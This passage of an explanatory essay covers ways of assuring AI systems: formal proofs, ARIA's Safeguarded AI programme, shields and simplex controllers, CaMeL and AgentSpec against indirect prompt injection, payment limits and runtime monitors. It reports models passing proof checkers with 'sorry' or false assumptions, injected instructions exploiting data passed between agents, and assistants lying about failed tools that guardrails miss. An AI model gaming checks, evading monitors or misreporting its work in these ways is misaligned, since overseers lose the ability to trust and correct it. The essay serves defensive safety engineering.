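The shuttle's specification is easy to write because it describes something a ruler can measure. No formula defines harm to a parent or a child. Even "no doses for children" is unclear in some cases, such as when a parent asks how much of a medicine a small adult could take. The pharmacy could write a longer specification with a clause for each difficulty it thinks of. It would then discover the missing clauses through failures and add them one by one, which would be patching the specification instead of the model.

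The proponents largely accept that this is the hard part. Ammann, who directs a British government programme based on the proposal, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as computers take over the work of proof, trust in the result depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that show people the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification before they approve it, and ways for those affected to deliberate about acceptable risk. She also suggests specifications that compare the AI system with doing nothing, so that nobody has to define every harm in absolute terms. This should help where people can recognise a bad outcome when they see it, but less so with open-ended advice, where the outcome depends on what the user does next.

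The world model can also be wrong. If a lorry's slipstream pushes the shuttle by 0.2 metres, it can end up 1.1 metres from the centre, although every step of the proof was correct. Ammann proposes checking during use whether observations still fit the world model, and having a verified backup controller take over from the main one if they don't. She also wants world models that can express ignorance about a probability instead of giving a single guess. These are sensible precautions for a shuttle, as long as the designer leaves enough margin for the backup to act after the first mismatch. But a language model's surroundings are mostly people, and nobody has a mathematical model of people accurate enough to prove what they will do with its advice.

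Critics' other main objection is that proofs don't scale. Skilled people have needed years to verify modest programs, and the competition shows that most provable networks are still small. Proponents reply that AI systems can do most of the work, because a proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check. The band from −1 to 1 is a simple certificate of this kind, since anyone who has it needs to check only one step of the shuttle's movement. For more complicated machines, researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. A verifier checks that the quantity this network computes never rises as the machine moves, just as the height of a ball never rises as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

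The idea works, but so far only on a small scale. The 2026 competition included a group of questions about such certificates for standard control tasks. The networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers described each machine's whole state.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann's programme belongs to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has given it £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, originally planned in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could help run things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. He also planned to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals against a world model and a specification.

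ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available, and progress had proved this false. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely.

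The programme now builds general tools for AI-assisted proof and applies them mainly to cybersecurity. Since 4 September 2026, ARIA has invited proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that its main security properties hold under stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate team will attack each finished system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's programme, the one most closely tied to the proposal, no longer aims to demonstrate a gatekeeper for powerful AI. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, so the change isn't evidence that the original proofs were impossible. The programme has moved to software, where specifications are clearest and proof has the best record. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood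 sustained attacks by expert teams, including on a manned helicopter. Schell asked for something similar in 1979, a small security kernel with a mathematical proof.

### Proofs about code that AI writes

A developer can also get a guarantee from a powerful model without verifying the model, by asking it for a program and a proof that the program is correct. A separate checker examines both, so it doesn't matter how the model produced them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language.

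One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of ones and zeros. The specification requires the result to be a list of ones and zeros whose value equals the sum of the two numbers. The model writes the program and any hints the checker needs, and the checker confirms that the specification holds for every pair of numbers or returns an error. In the experiments, models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the errors from earlier attempts.

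Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic checker. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself.

Those results are from 2025, and progress has been fast. DafnyBench is an easier set of 782 tasks, in which the program already exists and the model only has to supply the missing hints. The success rate on it rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, although the 96% counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model reached 89%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reports that its system, which keeps repairing its work in response to the checker's errors, solved 92.7%.

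Real software is harder, because a proof must fit with thousands of existing definitions. Researchers have begun to test this too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete unfinished proofs inside an existing project without changing its specification. *Vero* (2026) tests AI agents on building whole verified repositories.

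In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because the system has to prove correctness in all cases. That is true of the checker itself, but a system can still pass it without proving the program correct. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and Verus lets a programmer assume a false statement, from which anything follows. Bursuc and colleagues had to search the models' answers for such tricks, including some they discovered only during the experiments.

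A weak specification is harder to detect. If the binary addition task had required only a list of ones and zeros, a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications by hand, they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. A language model had dropped a condition from some while translating them, and people had written others incompletely. Other papers now address this problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail, and *DafnyCert* (2026) is about certifying how strong a specification is. Breen and colleagues also found that passing the checker and passing ordinary tests measure different things, so a developer needs both.

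Suppose the pharmacy asks a model to write a function that takes a product and a customer's age and returns either a dose or a referral to a pharmacist. The specification requires a referral for every customer under 12, whatever the product. A function that always returns a referral would satisfy this, so the pharmacy adds that adults must get the dose in the product leaflet. Once both conditions are proved, the function cannot return a dose for a customer under 12.

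The assistant still has to work out the age from what the parent writes. If a parent asks about "my little one" and the assistant enters an age of 30, the function will correctly return an adult dose. The proof rules out a wrong dose for the age entered, but it doesn't make the language model's reading of the question any more reliable. The assistant must also be unable to answer without calling the function, which requires a limit enforced outside the model.

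Patches weaken this kind of evidence much less than they weaken a record of tests. When an engineer changes the function, the checker rechecks the proof. If the proof still holds, the guarantee covers the new version as completely as the old one, without first needing a period of failure-free use. If the change has broken the proof, the engineer finds out before any parent has used the new version.

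## Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary code on the pharmacy's website can stop the assistant from showing a parent any dose that the verified function did not supply. Such a limit holds whatever the model produces, as long as the code is correct and the model cannot bypass it.

### Rules from failures and rules from hazards

The engineer's first patch, which blocked "child" near a figure in milligrams, also ran outside the model, but it was weak because the engineer had written it to fit one bad reply. A safety engineer would rather start from the harm, work out all the ways the system could cause it, and write a rule that blocks them before anything goes wrong.

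*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or shut for at least three seconds after each change.

If the tank overflows, the obvious patch of shutting the valve at 99 litres won't always prevent another overflow. If the valve opened a second ago, when the tank held 97 litres, it can't shut for another two seconds. In that time, up to 4 litres can flow into a tank with room for 1.

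An engineer can work backwards from the hazard. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody is drawing water. To keep the tank below 100 litres, the valve must never open when the level is above 93. Shutting the valve commits the system to three seconds without inflow, which can remove 3 litres, so it must never shut when the level is below 4. These two rules prevent every overflow and every dry tank, including those that nobody has seen.

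Limits enforced outside the model are only as good as the analysis used to set them. If a plumber fits a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, faster than the analysis assumed, the tank can overflow even though the valve opens at 93 litres. The analysis also leaves what the Air Force's handbook called "unidentified risk". Failures therefore remain useful, because an overflow would show that an assumption was wrong. The engineer should then find that assumption and recalculate the limit, since just lowering it from 93 to 92 litres would be another patch.

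### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A rule can list the cases it forbids and allow all others, or list the cases it permits and block all others, including harmless ones.

Suppose the pharmacy forbids any reply containing a digit that the dose function didn't supply. The assistant can still give a dose in words, such as "half a tablet". If it may instead only choose among 300 replies written by pharmacists, no wording of the question can make it invent a dose. But if those replies answer only 90% of questions, at 40,000 conversations an hour, 4,000 customers have to ask a person instead.

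*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports both kinds of error in safety rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for AI agents. One rule, meant to protect critical configuration files, recognised only the files and folders named in the examples and missed similar ones. Another, meant to prevent accidents with liquids, banned a household robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

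A rule the researchers wrote by hand did better. It let the robot pour only into objects on a list, such as houseplants. That one rule stopped 96 hazardous tasks, including pouring water over a laptop, even though it did not mention laptops.

Developers have to patch permitted lists too, but the complaints that prompt those patches are mostly about refusals. A customer who couldn't find out whether a tablet contains gelatine has lost a few minutes. (A refusal can do real harm when somebody needs urgent help, so the pharmacy should write that reply first.)

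### The simplex architecture

Whether a steering command is safe depends on the vehicle's position and speed, so nobody can make a useful list of safe commands. The simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) credits to Sha and colleagues, deals with this by using two controllers. The advanced controller normally operates the vehicle and can be an unverified neural network. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. A decision module, which engineers also verify, switches control between them.

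*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. The decision module has to switch to that controller before the system leaves the recoverable states, so it can't wait until something unsafe happens.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and a baseline controller that only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. From top speed it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If it is half a metre from a shelf at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent a collision. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the module hands control to the baseline controller whenever a robot at top speed is within 1.2 metres of an obstacle.

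*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the baseline controller doesn't have to be able to do the job. For a machine that moves boxes, it can just brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs one preset roll and pull.

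Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, list what a developer has to show when older, trusted control logic serves as the backup:

- the monitor detects that the system is leaving its bounds and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe
- the trusted logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the trusted logic fail

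None of these claims depends on the AI behaving well, so unlike most test results, they still hold if the developer patches or replaces the AI or lets it keep learning in use. If the AI behaves badly, the backup takes over more often and the robot moves fewer boxes. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, and developers can usually accept weaker evidence about reliability.

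How much the limit restricts the robot depends on what the engineers can prove about the baseline controller. If they can guarantee braking of only 1 metre per second squared, because the floor may be wet, the stopping distance doubles and the robot has to start braking 2.2 metres from every shelf. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, make the limit less restrictive by calculating the safe region for current conditions and choosing among several trusted controllers. Their mobile robot remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

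Other versions relax the original design. In the original, the baseline controller kept control permanently once it had taken over. Phan and colleagues return control to the network when it is safe and retrain the network on its mistakes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof about the baseline controller with checks during operation. In one case study, this architecture provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

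### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of the errors may be dangerous. A shield restricts the system to safe actions both during training and afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety requirement in a formal language.
2. They write a rough model of the surroundings, which has to state what could happen next but not how likely it is.
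3. A program treats the two as a game against the worst possible surroundings. It removes every state in which the requirement is already broken, then every state from which the surroundings can force the system into a removed one, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. The shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to one of the remaining states.

The game for the water tank has 602 states, and the program took less than a second to produce a shield that includes the 93-litre limit. The engineers can place the shield before the learning system, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second arrangement also works on a system that has finished training.

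The system cannot break the requirement as long as its surroundings behave in a way the model of them allows. Given that model, the shield blocks no more than it has to. But the shield has to stay in place after training, because the system may have learned to rely on it.

In all four of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, the shielded systems did at least as well at their tasks as the unshielded ones. A simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding didn't hurt performance partly because of the choice of tasks, since the car also lost reward when it crashed. Enforcing a requirement that conflicted with the task would reduce performance. Shields also need a model of the surroundings small enough to search, which is feasible for a water tank but not for a conversation.

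### Separating instructions from data

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. It may follow instructions it finds in what it reads, so an attacker can put instructions in an email for the agent to read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Suppose the pharmacy's accounts office asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in its inbox. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides this job between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

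1. A "privileged" model reads the office's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It passes the text of the bill to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns only the amount and the account number.
3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
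4. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

An instruction hidden in the bill cannot add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the bill. The bill's contents can at most affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows. But the hidden text may cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number as the electricity company's. Only a policy can stop that, and one of Nikolaou and colleagues' policies blocks every payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would stop the attacker but also block the genuine bill, because the amount comes from an email.

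*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which a central agent gives work to four specialised ones. Using CaMeL on every agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to plan how to handle data it hasn't seen. In a separate test with 949 attacks on each model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

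Both results come from CaMeL with no policies enabled, so they measure only the effect of fixing the program in advance. Policies would block more attacks and probably some legitimate tasks.

The remaining 0.2% of attacks all exploited a limit of the guarantee. CaMeL protects each agent separately, so when one agent passes data to another, the second may treat that data as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version that also separates instructions from data when agents communicate. No attack succeeded against it, but the agents' success rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

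### Checking each action against a policy

AgentSpec checks each action an agent takes without changing how the agent plans. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In Wang and colleagues' example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, to take a preset action or to have the language model re-examine its plan. That last response returns the decision to the model, so it can't support a guarantee.

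Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a household robot by giving it ten kinds of hazardous task. The robot carried out up to 79% of the tasks of a given kind without the rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, and checking the rules took milliseconds.

The overhead is much smaller than CaMeL's, but the guarantee is also much weaker. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the zero shows that the rules covered those risks, not that they would cover a new one. A rule's reliability also depends on its check. Comparing a recipient with a list of relatives is exact, but deciding whether code is dangerous requires interpretation. Rules that o1 generated for an agent that runs code caught 87% of the risky programs.

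Checking one action at a time can also waste work or miss a requirement about the whole task. A company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. AgentSpec or CaMeL could refuse the disconnection, but perhaps only after the agent has worked for an hour. Before any of the program written by CaMeL's privileged model runs, CaMeLoT checks every path through a simplified version of it. If a path breaks a policy, CaMeLoT returns that path to the model as feedback for another attempt. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

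### A payment agent with fixed limits

Suppose the pharmacy now has an agent pay all its suppliers. A hazard analysis identifies two harms that the business could not easily absorb: money going to a stranger, and a very large loss in one day. The pharmacy therefore puts a small payment service between the agent and the bank. The agent can send it only a supplier's number and an amount. The service pays if the supplier is one of 40 that staff have approved, the amount is at most £2,000, and the day's payments total at most £10,000.

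| What the model asks for | Result |
|---|---|
| £900 to an account named in a fraudulent email | Refused, as the recipient is not on the list |
| £19,000 for a bill of £190.00, after losing the decimal point | Refused, as it is over £2,000 |
| A sixth payment of £2,000 in one day | Refused, as it exceeds the daily total |
| £1,900 to an approved supplier who is owed £190 | Paid |
| A £600 bill that the agent has already paid | Paid |
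| £600 to the wrong approved supplier | Paid |

The first three harms are impossible whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker controls the model. If the pharmacy relied on testing alone, it would need three million error-free payments to support the much weaker claim that the agent pays a stranger less than once in a million payments. The daily limit matters as much as the limit on each payment, because a faulty agent could otherwise send £2,000 a thousand times.

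The last three harms remain because the service can't check whether a payment to an approved supplier is correct. It limits their size but not their frequency. If staff check the accounts only once every five working days, the agent could misdirect £50,000 before anyone noticed.

The pharmacy could reduce this remainder by having the service pay only for purchase orders that staff have entered, and only once per order. That would stop all three, provided that the orders are correct. It would also delay payment to every supplier whose order staff forgot to enter.

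The guarantee depends on several conditions outside the model. Only the service may hold the bank password, and the agent must not be able to edit the list of suppliers. The service must act on exactly the request it checked, which Multics failed to do. It must also handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, if £2,000 of the daily total is left, two £2,000 payments that arrive together could both go through. Engineers can test or prove these conditions because the service is a few pages of ordinary code.

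### Safe use of AI and safe AI

The pharmacy has made it safe, within limits, to use an agent that may not itself be safe. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers should generally aim for this "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", meaning models that are trustworthy in themselves. They take the distinction from Winther and Fredriksen.

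Bloomfield and Rushby's main reason is that assurance requires knowing how a system works, how it can fail and why it has the properties it needs. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about a trained model, and testing can't supply this knowledge. They expect training and prompts to remain imperfect because a language model has "huge numbers of individually rare defects", which is the heavy-tail argument again. They call the alignment of opaque models intractable.

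They also argue that a system with a specific purpose has specific hazards. Engineers can estimate how serious these are, work out how dependable the system has to be, and add several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. The pharmacy could set a daily limit of £10,000 because it knew what the agent was for and how much it could afford to lose.

One objection is that this approach relies on something outside the model, and general-purpose systems have less and less of it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe systems in which everything except the AI is "little more than a wrapper". When a language model writes software or does research, a correct result is hard to specify, so ordinary code may have no simple rule to check. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such a system will probably take more AI. They want the checker to differ from the system it checks and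 to be demonstrably more reliable, but demonstrating that means assuring an AI model, which is the task they hoped to avoid. The two models may also fail on the same inputs.

Winther and Fredriksen suggest that radar or laser sensors with simple rules can prevent collisions in driverless cars, leaving the AI to handle the rest of the driving. But the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses did not hit anything, so a limit against that failure has to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for perception may itself need AI.

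A model can also cause harm without malfunctioning. If it correctly explains how to make a biological weapon, the harm comes from the text alone, and no limit on payments or steering would prevent it. That leaves only safeguards that check the text, such as retrained guardrails, and these can make mistakes.

The reply is strongest against systems whose users want them to do anything a person could do at a computer, and much weaker when a company uses a general-purpose model for one job. The model behind the payment agent may also be able to write software and explain chemistry, but the payment service accepts only a supplier's number and an amount. In exchange for its guarantee, the pharmacy gives up everything else the model could do with a bank account.

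## What monitoring in use can show

The payment service can't check whether an approved supplier is owed the money, and no fixed limit can ensure that medical advice is correct. For failures like these, a developer can add a monitor, which is a component or process that watches the system in use and signals likely failures. A monitor meant to stop failures has to judge each case correctly before harm occurs. One meant to measure how often failures occur can be slower and examine only a sample, but the developer has to know how many failures it misses.

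### Checking conditions, inputs and the model itself

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some compare measured conditions, such as an aircraft's position, with the limits of the operating domain. Others compare the input with the training data and flag anything unfamiliar. A third group examines the model's internal values, confidence or output for signs that a particular answer is wrong. These checks can give different results, because a model may be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one.

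Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured four simple properties of each image, including brightness, and rejected images with extreme values. The last monitor compared the network's internal values with those recorded when it found the runway correctly. The table, calculated from their results on 2,212 images, shows how much each monitor helped.

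| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate on what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught half of the errors, but they did so by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance.

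The comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the stated limits, not to predict errors. Dario and colleagues also deliberately kept the unfamiliar-input monitor simple. When they blurred the images heavily, this monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. That may be the right response in an aircraft if the pilot has another way to land, but Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too much for safety-critical use.

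### Failures unlike the training examples

A guardrail is also a monitor, and the experiments on fixes showed that it can learn to detect a known threat very well. To test guardrails on unknown threats, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained one on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, 2026). They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar kinds of safe conversation.

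The guardrail caught 91% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but on average only 39% of the seven new kinds. It caught 83% of replies that tried to control the user, 46% of jailbreaks and none of the insecure code. It caught fewer than 1% of conversations in which the assistant lied about a missing or failed tool. In the training data, tools always worked and conversations that used them were labelled safe, so the guardrail learned to treat any tool use as safe.

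Feng and colleagues then added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations gives the actual words a low probability. The other records the guardrail's internal values for safe training conversations and calculates how far a new conversation lies from them. If *z* is the new list of values, *μ* the average list and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances, the distance *d* is given by

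*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

For a single value, *d* is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. (Sangfor's novelty detector uses the distance to the nearest training examples instead.)

With both detectors, the average share caught rose from 39% to 46%. Even the smallest guardrail tested did at least as well with detectors as one twenty times its size did without them. But the combination also flagged 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili, where the guardrail alone had flagged none. When the researchers used only the distance detector and added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to its reference data, the figure fell to 8%. A developer can patch this kind of false alarm with little data, but only after users in each new language or situation have run into it.

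Adding more guardrails trained on the same data did not help. Five guardrails, combined by taking their highest score, caught 37% of the new failures, slightly fewer than one guardrail alone. Their scores were highly correlated, so they mostly missed the same conversations. Broader training data improved detection of some new failures, such as hidden tool use, but made little difference to most.

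Commercial guardrails are trained on far more kinds of failure than this one was, so the 39% figure does not estimate how they would perform. The drop from 91% to 39% matters more, because a developer who tests a monitor only on known failures would report the higher figure.

### Confidence thresholds and checks on outputs

Many models produce a confidence score with each answer, and the developer can pass the least confident cases to a person. If the pharmacy did this for 1% of its 40,000 conversations an hour, its staff would have 400 to answer each hour. At three minutes each, that would take 20 pharmacists.

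A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases, where a handover matters most. Feng and colleagues asked a language model to rate its certainty about whether a conversation was acceptable. Adding this rating to their guardrail's score raised the share of new failures caught from 39% to only 41%, but it flagged just 1% of the Swahili conversations.

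Checks on a finished output can use information that isn't available earlier. The pharmacy could compare every dose in a reply with the product leaflet, and a camera system could flag a runway that vanishes for one frame. Some developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this had become less reliable with a newer model.

### Why most alarms are false

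When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations contain a dangerous dose, and that the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises

0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,009 alarms,

of which 9.5 are real, or about one in 1,050. If the failures are of a new kind and the monitor catches only 39% of them, one alarm in about 2,600 is real.

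At one minute per alarm, staff would need 167 hours to read them all. They would also see about a thousand harmless conversations for each dangerous one, which makes it easy to stop paying attention. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000.

A second monitor that reads only the flagged conversations can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, 9 real failures and about 100 false alarms remain, so about one alarm in 12 is real. Monitors trained on the same data are unlikely to be that independent, as the group of five guardrails showed.

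Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many also depends on what happens after an alarm. If the website replaces each flagged reply with advice to ask a pharmacist, 1% of customers are slightly inconvenienced and the pharmacy prevents nine or ten dangerous doses. Many pharmacies would accept that. The same false-alarm rate would be intolerable if each alarm stopped a car in traffic.

### Acting before the harm

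Even a correct alarm cannot prevent harm if the harmful step has already happened and nobody can undo it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the robotaxi did not wait for remote help before moving again. Someone looking at the scene a few seconds later could have understood what had happened, but too late to prevent it.

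Detection and response therefore have to finish before the irreversible step. If the pharmacy's assistant shows each word as the model produces it, a parent may read the dose before the monitor has checked the sentence. The website can avoid this by holding each reply until the check is complete. It could also hold payments overnight, which would slow them but give staff until morning to examine an alarm.

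### When people provide remote help

Driverless taxis already depend on handing over to people. Koopman argues that remote help makes them safe only if four conditions hold: the car requests help in time, and the remote assistant understands the situation, has the time and authority to resolve it, and makes the right decision. If each condition held in 95% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all four would hold in only 81% of cases. Koopman (2026) adds in a set of slides that the car should reduce the risk as soon as it detects an edge case, and that a skilled assistant must be available.

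Outsiders know little about how reliably cars ask for help in time. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies that answered questions about remote help refused to disclose how often their cars receive it. Even that figure would not include the more dangerous cases, in which a car should have asked for help but drove on.

Koopman estimates that an assistant can take tens of seconds or longer to understand a situation. An assistant who sees a person lying on the road may have to check earlier video to learn whether the car hit them or they tripped. The senator's report focuses more on network delays, which average between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds one way, depending on the company. Those delays are dangerous when someone steers a car remotely, but they are short compared with the time needed to understand a complicated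 scene. The report also criticises Waymo because half of its assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence. That is a reasonable concern, though the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan.

Whether there is enough time depends partly on how many cars need help at once. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute, which is probably plenty on an ordinary day. But if 1,000 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about seven minutes.

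Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The sudden increase in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Staffing for the average number of requests leaves too few people to respond when an event makes many cars need help at once.

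There is little evidence on correct decisions. All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed its assistant's wrong answer. It's hard to see how a car could reliably reject bad advice, since it asks for help when its own software can't decide. In Koopman's example, a car asks for help because it can't determine the colour of a traffic light. If the assistant says green and the light is red, the car has little basis for rejecting the answer.

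*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, a 2025 study in Las Vegas, examined 183 occasions when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. Steering a car from a distance is harder than answering a question about a bus, so the study can't supply an error rate for remote assistants, but it shows why a company should measure that rate instead of assuming that they will answer correctly.

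### Measuring the failure rate from alarms

A monitor that is useful for stopping failures may still be a poor way to count them. Suppose that dangerous doses rise from 10 to 100 per million conversations. The expected number of alarms rises from about 10,009 to about 10,094, but chance alone typically moves the number by about 100, so a chart of daily alarms would not reveal the change.

The pharmacy could estimate the number of failures by having staff read every alarm for a while, count the real failures and divide by the share that the monitor catches. With 9.5 real failures found and a catch rate of 95%, this correctly gives 10. But if the failures are of a new kind and the monitor catches only 39% of them, staff will find about 4, and dividing by 95% will still give about 4 instead of 10. To find the rest, staff would also have to read conversations from the roughly 990,000 that the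 monitor did not flag.

For more common failures, a small random sample is enough to correct an automatic grader. Suppose a grader marks 4% of 100,000 replies as unhelpful. Pharmacists recheck a random 1,000 of the 100,000 replies, or 1%, and find that the grader's figure is one percentage point too low on that sample. The corrected estimate is 5%.

In many applications, even a small set of correct answers is hard to get. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list this problem, among others, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. They held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system still works as intended, provides a steady service, serves its users well, resists attack, complies with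 the law and benefits society.

The practitioners in Rao and colleagues' study wanted monitoring but had no agreed standards for what to measure or how. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Logs are scattered across different companies' computers and may contain private information, and human reviewers can't keep up with rapid growth in use. The study did not test any remedies, so it is better evidence of how immature monitoring is than of which methods work.

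### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or surroundings. Drift detectors compare recent data with earlier data and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such a detector on the scores of several guardrails. It detected 87% of 800 deliberate changes in the inputs, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10% depending on the guardrail. Detection took an average of 40 to 46 steps in the stream of inputs, but about 94 when Llama Guard received text that mixed languages. The detector did worst on adversarial suffixes, which are strings that attackers add to a request. For one guardrail, it made no valid detection in 13 of 40 trials with these suffixes.

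A detector that compares batches of data has to wait for each batch to fill, which delays detection. Judging each input separately is faster, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that it may be somewhat less accurate. Comparing batches can also miss rare events. If one parent in a million asks a question that produces a dangerous dose, that question has almost no effect on the overall distribution.

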